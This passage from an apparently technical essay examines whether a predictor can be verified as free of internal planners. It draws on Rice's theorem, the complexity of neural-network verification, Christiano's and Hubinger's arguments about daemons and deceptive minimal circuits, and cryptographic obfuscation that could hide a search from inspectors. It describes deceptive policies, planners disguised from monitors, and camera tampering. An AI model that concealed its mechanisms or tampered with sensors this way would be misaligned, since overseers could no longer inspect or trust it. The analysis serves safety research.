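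Whether a gated predictor whose planner never runs counts as goal-free depends on the definition. If containing planner code disqualifies a program, every gated predictor fails, and reaching that verdict doesn't require solving the halting problem. A cautious reviewer might prefer this rule because a later change to the program could activate the planner. If only a planner that runs disqualifies a program, some gated predictors are goal-free, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every gated predictor whether it is one of them.

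The second question becomes decidable if we limit the length of the input. With at most N flips there are (N+1)(N+2)/2 combinations of head and tail counts, so we can run the program on each and watch for A. This finishes if the program always halts. For a gated predictor, one history of N flips is enough, because a machine that has halted stays halted.

The result holds only for histories of up to N flips. A check with N = 6 would correctly find that the planner in the seven-step example never runs on histories of that length, but the planner would run on the next flip. Someone relying on the check would have to make the program refuse longer histories. For predictors with richer inputs than two counts, there can also be far too many cases to check in practice.

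For any one history, we can easily find out whether the planner runs, but no algorithm can do this for all histories at once. Moyen and Simonsen prove a result with a similar structure. They number the steps of a machine's run and define two relations. One links the situations before and after each even-numbered step, and the other does the same for odd-numbered steps. Each relation is easy to decide by itself because it never links two steps in a row. Using both, we can follow the run from its start and reach a halting situation exactly when the machine halts, so the combined relation is undecidable.

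### Running cost

Other researchers have extended Rice's theorem to classes of mechanism properties. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) explains that the original theorem does not cover a program's resource use, relations between its variables, or events during a computation that do not affect the output. A gated predictor's call to A is such an event, so one of the extensions might cover it.

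*The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) extends Rice's theorem to account for the resources a program uses. A set of programs is a complexity clique if, for each program in it, the set also contains every other program that computes the same function and whose resource use grows at the same rate. Two programs' resource use grows at the same rate if, on large inputs, each uses at most a fixed multiple of what the other uses. Every complexity clique is undecidable unless it contains all programs or none.

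*Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) works through the example of sorting. Insertion sort and merge sort both put a list in order, but for a list of n items the running time of insertion sort grows as n² and that of merge sort as n log n. "Sorts correctly in time that grows as n log n" is a mechanism property, since merge sort has it and insertion sort lacks it. Asperti's theorem shows that this property is undecidable.

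The theorem also requires an interpreter, a program that can run any other program, whose running time grows at the same rate as that of the program it runs. Whether such an interpreter exists depends on the model of computation. Single-tape Turing machines have one, but multi-tape machines seem not to.

"Runs a planner" fails an earlier requirement because it is not a complexity clique. A program could first run A on 3 heads and 1 tail, throw the result away, and then return the answer from D's formula. This program runs a planner and D does not, but both compute the same function, and their work grows at the same rate because the search adds a fixed amount of work on every input.

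### Partly behavioural sets

In 2019, Moyen and Simonsen weakened the condition in Rice's theorem. As Baldan and colleagues restate the result, a set of programs is undecidable if there is one function whose programs are all in the set and another whose programs are all outside it. The set can include all, some or none of the programs for any other function.

For instance, one such set contains every program that either returns 1 on input 0 or has fewer than twenty instructions. This is a mechanism property because it depends partly on a program's length. If the language has a finite list of possible instructions, there are only finitely many programs that short, so some function that does not return 1 on input 0 can be computed only by longer programs. The set contains every program that always returns 1 but no program for that function, so it is undecidable.

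"Runs a planner" does not meet even this weaker condition, which would require some function to have no program that runs a planner. Every function has a program that runs one, because we can add a search whose result is ignored to the start of any program, even one that then loops forever. "Never runs a planner" also fails, because the condition would require some function to have only programs that never run a planner.

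The 2019 theorem also has a more general form, which replaces "computes the same function" with another relation between programs. We can call two programs equivalent if they compute the same function and either both run a planner on some input or neither does. The theorem then covers "runs a planner", as long as we can always switch between two programs in a way that no algorithm can predict.

For any programs F, G and X, there is a program that first simulates X on input 0, then continues as F if X returns 0 and as G if X returns 1. No algorithm can separate all the programs that return 0 on input 0 from all those that return 1, so no algorithm can separate all the programs equivalent to F from all those equivalent to G, unless F and G are equivalent to each other. This assumes that simulating X does not count as running a planner. Under that assumption, the general theorem applies, and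 "runs a planner" is undecidable. Setting F to D and G to A also shows that no algorithm can accept every planner-free exact predictor and reject every one that plans, which the gated predictors showed directly.

### Records of a computation

Baldan and colleagues define an abstract semantics as a rule that gives every program a record for each input, together with a standard for when two programs' records are equivalent. The record could be the program's answer, the number of steps it took, or whether some event happened during the run. They prove that if the semantics meets two conditions, any set that contains every program with one kind of record and no program with another is undecidable.

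The first is the *strong smn property*, named after a standard theorem about fixing some of a program's inputs in advance. Suppose program a takes two inputs, and program b computes the first of them from x. An algorithm must be able to combine a, b and x into a single program s that takes only the second input, y. In symbols,

record of a on (b(x), y) ≡ record of s on y.

If b never halts on x, the left side is blank for every y. Some program must therefore have a record equivalent to a completely blank one.

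The second is *fairness*. There must be an interpreter whose record, when it runs any program, is equivalent to that program's own record.

The obvious record for our purpose, 1 if a planner runs on the input and 0 if it does not, always has a value, even when the program runs forever. No program therefore has a blank record, so the strong smn property fails if equivalent records have to be identical. The number of different variables that a program uses during its run, an example from Baldan and colleagues, has the same defect.

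We can repair this by recording the program's answer together with the 1 or 0, and leaving the record blank when the program does not halt. The two conditions then conflict. The first requires the combined program to compute b(x) without running a planner, because its record must reflect only what a does. The second requires the interpreter to run a planner exactly when the program it is interpreting does. If simulating a planner counts as running one, an ordinary interpreter is fair, but computing b(x) may involve simulating a planner inside b. If simulation does not count, we can compute b(x) safely, but an ordinary interpreter never runs a planner.

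Both conditions hold if we define running a planner as calling one marked routine, such as A's code. The combined program can simulate b without calling the marked routine, and the interpreter can be written to call its own copy of the routine whenever the program it interprets does. The theorem therefore applies to "runs a planner". Under a looser definition it may not apply, and we then have to prove undecidability by a direct construction, such as the predictor that tests an equation.

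The proof of the theorem depends on programs that refer to their own code. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, and Baldan and colleagues extend it to every semantics that meets their two conditions. In our case, let C be any check that always halts and returns either "plans" or "never plans". We can then write a predictor that does the opposite of what C predicts:

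```
contrary(h, t):
    if C(code of contrary) = "plans":
        return D(h, t)
    else:
        return A(h, t)
```

This program always halts and gives D's answer on every input, but C misjudges it. So every check that halts on all programs misjudges at least one exact predictor.

The check on bounded inputs is not a counterexample, because it is only guaranteed to be correct for programs that always halt. It works by running the program it is given. If we used it as C, it would run `contrary`, which would start the check again, and neither would ever finish. So `contrary` would not always halt, and the guarantee would not cover it.

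### Unavoidable false positives

Since every check that always halts makes mistakes, a cautious designer might choose which kind to accept. A check could flag every program that runs a planner, but it would also produce false positives by flagging some programs that never run one.

Baldan and colleagues prove that such a check has infinitely many false positives and that, for every possible record, it flags at least one program with that record. If the planner is a marked routine, the flagged programs therefore include an exact coin predictor that never plans.

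Any check that flags every gated predictor whose planner runs must also flag infinitely many whose planner never runs, even though all these programs compute D's function. If there were only finitely many such false positives, we could list them and use the check, corrected by the list, to decide whether any machine T halts, which is impossible.

Baldan and colleagues illustrate the problem using a check for programs that can output zero, which a programmer might use to look for possible divisions by zero. If the check always halts and returns "yes" only when a program can output zero, it must return "no" for at least one program computing each function, including the function that outputs zero on every input. They also show that a check for programs whose complexity grows at least as fast as n³ must fail to recognise some whose complexity grows exponentially. They conclude that a "no" from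 such a check gives no certain information about what the program computes or its complexity. Similarly, if a check never misses a planner, a flag from it gives no certain information about whether the program plans.

Tools that analyse code without running it often accept errors of this kind. Michael Karr's algorithm, for example, finds equations such as 2x − 3y = 1 that hold between a program's variables at a given point in its code. It can do this for programs with a restricted set of instructions if it treats every branch as one the program might take. An analysis that treated gated predictors this way would flag all of them, because it would treat the branch where T has halted as possible.

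The problem becomes undecidable when we take the conditions on branches into account. Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl proved this for programs that can test whether such equations hold. Baldan and colleagues show that it is also true of programs that can only set a variable to zero, copy it, add one to it, and test whether it equals another variable or a fixed number. These programs can't directly test whether x and y are different, but they can start a new variable z at either x + 1 or y + 1 and count upwards. If x is 2 and y is 5, z can start at 3 and reach 5. If x and y are equal, z starts above both and never matches either. With this test, the programs can simulate any computer, and they have a path to their final instruction exactly when the simulated computation halts. If we put a planner at that point, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the program can reach it.

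The theorem does not determine how often false positives occur among programs that people actually write. A check could pass only the exact text of D and flag every other program. It would have infinitely many false positives but would never pass a planner, and a developer who wanted a certified coin predictor could use D.

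## A neural network of fixed size

The gated predictors are hard to check because they accept histories of any length. A trained neural network usually accepts inputs of limited size, stores each number in a fixed number of bits and takes a fixed number of steps to answer. Every question about such a network's answers is decidable, although many would take far too long to settle.

### Running every input

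A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to that sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In a feedforward network, the numbers pass through each layer once. A unit's output on a particular input is its activation.

A fixed number of input bits allows only finitely many inputs, and every run ends, so we can run the network on every input and record all its answers and activations. Any question we can compute from this record is decidable. For example, we can decide whether the network ever returns a probability above 0.99. We can also decide questions about its mechanism, such as whether unit 12 ever exceeds 5. If a definition of "planner" specified exactly which patterns of activations count as running one, we could decide whether the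 network ever runs a planner.

The same procedure works for a network of any size. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the theorem's proof relies on a program that can run any other program for as long as it takes, which a fixed network can't do. For example, a gated predictor built as a network for histories of at most 100 flips could simulate its Turing machine for only 100 steps.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the size of the input. A network with 20 input bits needs 1,048,576 runs, which take about a second at a million runs per second. With 64 bits, the same computer would need more than half a million years. A language model that takes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. For a model like this, decidability helps in practice only if there is a much faster method than running every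 input.

### Unlimited memory and unlimited inputs

Undecidability returns if a network's memory can grow without limit. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which process a sequence and feed earlier results back into later steps. Every non-trivial behavioural property of the networks it studies is undecidable, including whether small changes to the input always produce small changes in the output. The theorem does not cover properties such as running time.

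Dantsin and Wolpert's machines have infinitely many registers, each of which can hold any whole number, and instructions for adding 1, subtracting 1 and jumping to another instruction. These instructions alone can run any program, without the vector operations that make the machines resemble neural networks. The theorem therefore does not apply to a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and fixed precision. Dantsin and Wolpert note that it does not rule out algorithms that test restricted classes of networks.

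A loop also needs memory that can grow. Suppose a language model repeatedly adds its most likely next token to a text but reads only the last 1,000 tokens. Like the Turing machine confined to 32 cells, it can be in only finitely many situations, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself forever.

Inputs of unlimited length can cause undecidability even if the network only classifies the input it receives. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformer encoders, which process a whole text at once, and ask whether a given encoder accepts any input at all. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, ask the same about networks that update a running summary as they go through a text. The answers depend on what is limited:

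| Input length | Precision of the numbers | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | No |
| Unlimited | Grows with the logarithm of the input length | No |
| Limited | Unlimited | Yes |
| Unlimited | Fixed | Yes |

To prove undecidability, Alsmann and Lange let the input be a transcript of a simple computer's run. The network checks that each step follows from the one before and that the last step halts, so it accepts some input exactly when that computer halts. With fixed precision, the network's summary can take only finitely many values. A long enough input must produce the same summary twice, and cutting out the part in between doesn't change the result. So if the network accepts anything, it accepts an input below a known length, which a finite search will find.

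### Hard in the worst case

Questions about a feedforward network can be decidable even when its inputs are arbitrary real numbers. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) ask whether a given network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. If the second list describes harmful outputs, "no" means that the network produces none of them on any input that satisfies the first list.

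For any input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through, or off, returning 0. Once we choose which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input fits the choice and both lists. With 20 ReLU units there are at most 2²⁰ choices, or 1,048,576 again, but they cover infinitely many inputs. Sälzer and Lange conclude that if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, the problem takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

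Without that limit, the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is the list of units that are on. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Checking whether every permitted input avoids the harmful outputs is the opposite question. It is coNP-complete, because the same short evidence now proves a "no" answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for either question would also answer the other.

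The proof of hardness turns logical formulas into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) is 1 when at least one of x, y and z is true, and 0 when none is. A formula that requires three such clauses to hold can be true exactly when their three outputs can add up to 3. Since inputs can be any real number, the network also computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ for each input x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced this argument, but its component for restricting inputs to 0 and 1 allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange corrected the argument and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

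Other behavioural questions are about as hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a single ReLU layer always gives different outputs for different inputs.

These results describe the worst case over all networks and specifications, so a particular network may be easy to check. The algorithm in *Reluplex* considers the on and off cases of a unit separately only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that it often doesn't have to. Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex algorithm to check properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. It could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

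In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) draws the broader conclusion that deciding any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability claim does not cover language models with a fixed context window and finite precision, so for them the argument rests on NP-hardness. But the cited proof concerns a problem in which the inequalities are part of the question, and it does not show that every non-trivial property is hard to decide. For example, "returns a positive number when every input is 0" is a non-trivial behavioural property, and running the network once decides it.

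### Testing inputs and reading the network

Agarwal's other theorem is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once if alignment depends on behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. A sound verifier never passes a misaligned system, a complete one passes every aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that a tractable verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may behave identically on all of them.

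Agarwal illustrates this with systems that take a number x between 0 and 1 and return 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. A system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input in that range must give both the same verdict. Any n test inputs leave an untested gap at least 1/(n+1) wide.

The argument is sound for verifiers that can only test inputs, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. Such a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and tractable even though the range of inputs is infinite. Sälzer and Lange's algorithm for a limited number of ReLU units also covers infinitely many inputs without trying them one by one. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if every problem in NP had a polynomial-time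 algorithm, but in that case there would be a fast, exact test of linear inequalities over all real inputs. The theorem limits what we can certify from a system's behaviour, but its proof does not extend to certification from the system's code.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output. The desired property was an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast method that calculates a guaranteed range for each unit certified boxes covering up to 49% of that region, but it was inconclusive on larger ones because its ranges were too loose. Agarwal presents this as confirmation that the three aims conflict, but an exact check of the whole region would have been easy. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a line, 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear in each piece.

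### A tolerance of one in a billion

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that tolerating a small proportion of unsafe outputs does not make verification easier. Yao considers a policy that gives an output for each m-bit input, and asks whether the proportion of inputs with unsafe outputs is at most ε. In the proof, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a policy that is safe on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. The policy is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

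If ε is below 2⁻ᵐ, even one unsafe input exceeds the tolerance, so the problem remains coNP-complete. The proof does not support Yao's further claim that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, as high-stakes systems might require, is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. It covers that tolerance only for policies with at most 29 input bits, because 2⁻ᵐ is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ for 29 bits but about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 30. Those policies have at most 536,870,912 inputs, and a computer could try them all.

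For larger policies, random testing can give useful evidence. If more than one input in a billion is unsafe, three billion random tests will reveal an unsafe output with a probability of about 95%. The tester must draw the inputs from the same distribution that defines the tolerance and be able to recognise an unsafe output. Another construction shows that it can still be hard to decide exactly whether a policy stays within a fixed tolerance. It gives the policy as many unsafe inputs as the tolerance allows, then adds more only if a formula can be false. But these hard cases lie close to the tolerance, and a tester who requires a safety margin need not distinguish between them.

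Yao also offers a general theorem for extending impossibility results from zero tolerance to positive tolerances. Yao's proof assumes that every system that meets a looser limit also meets a stricter one, when the reverse is true.

Yao's link between hardness and capability has a similar problem. Yao defines a system's capability as the number m of inputs on which it can implement any yes-or-no function, but the proof uses m as the number of bits in each input, which allows 2ᵐ inputs. Under the definition, m runs would be enough to check the m inputs. The theorem therefore does not show that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with capability.

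Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable system may seek out the rare situations in which it can do harm. That is a good reason to require safety on every input, but coNP-completeness also concerns the worst case over policies. If a system searches for dangerous inputs, its safety is not necessarily hard to verify. Someone might be able to design a network whose safety is hard to verify, but that would have to be shown separately.

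### Systems of every finite size

Undecidability can also return if we ask for a guarantee that covers every finite size at once. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no search can confirm every first-order sentence that is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and a first-order sentence describes those relations using terms such as "for every", "there is", "and" and "not".

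For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt. The sentence specifies the order of the steps, the starting tape, the machine's rules and a moment at which the machine halts. Some finite structure satisfies the sentence if and only if the machine halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever, and no search can confirm this for every machine that runs forever.

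A developer with a particular computer needs an answer about one finite system, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this is decidable. It is also decidable for all systems up to a given size, because there are finitely many of them. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless concludes that finite hardware does not avoid undecidability, partly in reply to a proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems that always halt. This conclusion relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, in which the sentence varies and the question covers structures of every finite size.

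If a self-modifying system has fixed memory, its code is part of that memory, and we can treat every modification as a step between finitely many states. Only a system that can keep acquiring memory without limit is open to Gumbau Mezquita's objection that it might change into a configuration nobody has checked.

Someone certifying a method for building ever larger networks might still want a guarantee that covers every size. Suppose that for each N we turn the same gated predictor into a network for histories of up to N flips. We can check each network by running it, but deciding whether any network in the series ever runs A's search is the halting problem again. Some methods do have proofs for every size. If we used D's formula instead, the same short argument would show that none of the networks runs A.

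Gumbau Mezquita adds that even one fixed environment can be PSPACE-hard to check. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. But PSPACE-hardness describes how the computation required grows over an unlimited number of cases, and there is only one case if both the environment and the safety requirement are fixed. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions on an ordinary board. The complexity result that the paper cites concerns boards of every size, so it does not show that the ordinary game is hard to solve.

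### From outputs to planners

The hardness results of Agarwal, Yao and Gumbau Mezquita concern what a system outputs. Gumbau Mezquita explicitly treats safety as a property of a system's behavior, not its source code. Even a verifier that could check outputs instantly could not distinguish between a network built from A and one built from D, because the two give the same answers.

Sälzer and Lange's method can also answer some questions about mechanism. For example, we can find out whether a hidden unit can ever exceed 5 by connecting it to an extra output and treating the question as one about outputs. To look for a planner this way, we would first have to specify which activations amount to a search over possible answers. The difficulty of recognising a mechanism is separate from that of finding a harmful output.

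## A planner disguised inside a circuit

With an exact definition of a planner, we could decide whether a network of fixed size ever runs one by trying every input, but this would usually take far too long. A developer needs to know whether recognising a planner is feasible. Researchers often study such questions using *circuits*, collections of logic gates with no loops. A circuit takes a fixed number of bits, each gate computes once, and the final gates give the answer. We can rewrite any feedforward network with fixed precision as a circuit.

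### The smallest circuit for a task

We might not need to recognise planners if we could choose a circuit too small to contain one. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano (2018) imagines searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past. The search may find a daemon, Christiano's term for a system with its own aims that predicts well because the search would otherwise reject it. In other circumstances, it might give answers that serve those aims instead. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon.

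Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't contain a daemon. If a daemon concludes through complicated reasoning that it should predict well, a circuit that predicts well without that reasoning would be smaller, and it couldn't reach a different conclusion later. Program A, which predicts coin flips well in order to stay in use, is a simple, harmless version of a daemon. For histories of up to 100 flips, a circuit for A has to score as many as 101 fractions, while a circuit for D only has to do a few additions. We can shrink A's circuit by replacing its search with D's formula.

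The natural way to prove this intuition is to show how to turn any circuit that contains a daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. Christiano objects that the daemon might be obfuscated, with cryptography tangling together the different parts of its computation. Then no efficient procedure could produce the smaller circuit, which rules out most of the obvious proof strategies.

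The objection does not show that a smallest circuit can be a daemon. If an obfuscated circuit for A is larger than D's circuit and gives the same answers, it is not the smallest circuit for the task. A proof might still show that a smaller circuit always exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

With such a proof, a developer would still have to find the smallest circuit, which is hard even without obfuscation. If a logical formula is never true, the smallest circuit that computes it just returns 0. Anyone who could always reduce a circuit to its smallest equivalent could therefore tell whether a formula is ever true, which is an NP-complete problem. Christiano also notes that almost all realistic training methods strongly favour simple programs over small computations, and he values the question mainly for the concepts that answering it might produce.

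### Tasks that involve learning

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the smallest circuit that performs well on a task is sometimes dangerous if two assumptions hold. The first is that, for some set of tasks, this circuit works by machine learning. It searches for a good policy for the task it faces and then runs that policy. This could be true of tasks such as "classify this image according to these training data". The second is that, on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, which performs well at first but later causes harm. The circuit as a whole has to be small, but it need not search for small policies.

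The proof combines all the tasks into one. At the start, the environment picks a task at random and shows the circuit which one it is, and the task doesn't change after that. Average performance on the combined task equals average performance over the original set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given level is the same for both. That circuit sometimes receives the task on which it finds a deceptive policy, so the smallest circuit for a single task can sometimes be deceptive.

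A comment on Hubinger's post points out that the proof uses no property of deception. It would work equally well for any other yes-or-no property of what the circuit does on a task. It also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. Hubinger agreed, but replied that the account of machine learning gives a reason to believe that such a set of tasks exists. The case for deception therefore rests on the assumptions, not the proof.

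Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all, since it could have good policies for all the tasks built in. Hubinger answered that a table of policies grows with every task but a learning algorithm doesn't, so learning eventually takes less space. The commenter accepted that a table would fail on an unlimited set of inputs but still expected well-chosen rules for solving the tasks directly to beat a search, and neither side had a proof.

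A goal-free predictor has to meet a stricter standard than Christiano's, because a circuit that searches for high-scoring policies contains a planner under the structural definition even if every policy it finds is harmless. If search is ever the most compact way to do a task, as it might be for predicting a chess program's moves, then the smallest circuit for a task is not guaranteed to be goal-free.

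### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers have defined program obfuscation precisely. Ideally, the code of an obfuscated program would reveal nothing that we couldn't learn by giving the program inputs and reading its answers. *Obfuscation* (2026), a blog post, explains that this has been known since 2001 to be impossible in general. Code always reveals something more, because we can do things with it such as running the program on its own code.

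Researchers then turned to a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) gives the formal definition. An obfuscator O is an efficient procedure that makes random choices as it rewrites a circuit. The rewritten circuit must give the same answer as the original on every input. And if C₀ and C₁ are circuits of equal size that compute the same function, then for every efficient test Q,

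| Pr[Q(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[Q(O(C₁)) = 1] | is negligible.

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the security parameter, a number that the obfuscator's user can increase for greater security.

D and A compute the same function, so the definition applies to circuits for them that are the same size. To get such circuits, we can limit both to histories of up to 100 flips and add gates with no effect to D's circuit until it is as large as A's. If an efficient test passes obfuscated versions of D's circuit 95% of the time, it must also pass obfuscated versions of A's circuit almost exactly 95% of the time, so it can't reliably pass D and reject A. This is true even if the test reads every gate, runs the circuit on inputs of its choice and records all the activations, or uses another AI system to examine the code.

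An observer with unlimited time could do better by running the obfuscator on both circuits with every possible sequence of random choices and checking which of them could have produced the circuit in question. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) cites a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum that no obfuscator can hide the difference between all such pairs from this observer, unless an infinite hierarchy of complexity classes built on NP collapses to a finite number of levels. Most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse. The security of obfuscation therefore depends on limits to what an observer can compute.

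The disguise also depends on the observer having only the finished circuit. Someone who obfuscated D could publish D's original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. Anyone could rerun the obfuscator with these and check that it produces the finished circuit. The published record is therefore a certificate that the finished circuit came from D, even if no efficient test could show this from the finished circuit alone.

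### The assumptions behind obfuscation

Nobody has proved unconditionally that secure obfuscators exist. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed one whose security follows from four assumptions:

- Certain problems are hard in groups with a bilinear map, a mathematical operation used in elliptic-curve cryptography.
- Learning with errors (LWE) is hard. The problem is to find a secret list of numbers from linear equations that each contain a small random error.
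- Learning parity with noise is hard. This is a similar problem in which most of the equations are exactly right and a few are wrong by a random amount.
- There is a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and each bit of its output depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves very large cases of some lattice problems much faster than any previously known algorithm. The algorithm exploits the algebraic patterns in structured lattices, which cryptographers use for efficiency (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum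 computers, but generic LWE apparently still does.

Jain and colleagues assume that generic LWE is hard, so the new algorithm does not undermine their construction. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices with classical or quantum computers. Other results from Anthropic's work strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

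A large quantum computer would defeat this obfuscator by breaking its assumption about bilinear maps. Barhoush and colleagues say that no obfuscator built on well-founded assumptions is known to resist quantum attacks. The lattice-based candidates all rely on new, non-standard assumptions, and *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that many of these have turned out to be false.

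The November results may matter more for these candidates. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) bases its obfuscator partly on NTRU, a structured-lattice problem. Ryan lists an NTRU-based signature standard among those whose security analysis the results could affect. But the new algorithm works for particular kinds of structured lattice, so someone would have to show that it applies to the lattices in this obfuscator.

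Another AI result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, concerns the strength of the four assumptions. The hypothesis held that some logical problems with n variables need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. CIRG mentions slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices that use this refutation. Jain and colleagues need their problems to resist attacks that take 2^(λᶜ) steps, where λ is the security parameter and c is some constant above 0 that can be much smaller than 1. An algorithm that only slightly improves on exponential time does not contradict that requirement. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is the same as exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

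So there is good reason to think that an inspector with ordinary computers could not feasibly tell some circuits for D and A apart. These circuits exist only in theory, however. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), running one of the mainstream obfuscation protocols would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A newer design called diamond iO is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions.

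### Does obfuscated A contain a planner?

If no efficient test can separate obfuscated A from obfuscated D, and obfuscated A still contains a planner, then planners can be undetectable. But the definition of obfuscation doesn't guarantee that obfuscated A still contains one. For example, a procedure could take any circuit, find all the smallest circuits that compute the same function, and return the first of them in alphabetical order. It would turn A and D into the same circuit, making the results indistinguishable, and it would meet both conditions in the definition except that it is too slow. If the procedure removed A's search, the resulting circuit would contain no planner to detect.

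*Obfuscation (Part II)* explains that the known constructions instead carry out the original computation in encrypted form and decrypt only the final result. If we obfuscated A in this way, the circuit would still score each fraction and compare the scores, but under encryption. Someone with the secret key could decrypt the scores and watch the search take place. It seems reasonable to say that this circuit contains a planner, much as an encrypted letter still contains a message.

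This answer requires a definition of "planner" that lets us decode a circuit's activations before looking for a search, but limits the decoding. Without a limit, we could claim to have found a search in D's circuit by using a decoder that ignores the activations and computes A's scores itself. We could require the decoder to be much simpler than the search it reveals, but A's search is so simple that a decryption program might not meet this requirement. If the planner were as large as a chess program, a short key and a standard decryption method might be simple enough. The definition would then count the encrypted search as a planner even though nobody without the key could find it.

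We could instead define a planner as something that a particular efficient test detects. This rules out undetectable planners, but the test must then flag obfuscated A and obfuscated D at nearly the same rate. A developer has to accept either a definition that some circuits meet undetectably or one that doesn't distinguish encrypted search from encrypted arithmetic.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated planner like this, because encrypting a network's intermediate steps would make it enormously larger without improving its predictions. This is a judgement about what training favours, and no theorem rules the possibility out. Trained networks can also be hard to read for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Results about obfuscation show that no efficient method can recognise planners in every circuit, at least if encrypted search counts as planning, but a method might still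 work on the networks that training produces.

### One predictor with two mechanisms

Obfuscation concerns two programs that compute the same function. A related problem arises when a single program can reach the same answer in different ways on different inputs. Christiano discusses this problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for alignment methods that work even in the worst case.

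Suppose we choose between plans by asking a predictor what our cameras will show. The predictor may forecast smiling faces because a plan would make people happy, or because the plan would lead someone to tamper with the cameras. If these forecasts come from different mechanisms inside the predictor, we could detect the difference and reject plans that involve tampering. ARC hoped to show that there is always an efficient way to tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart.

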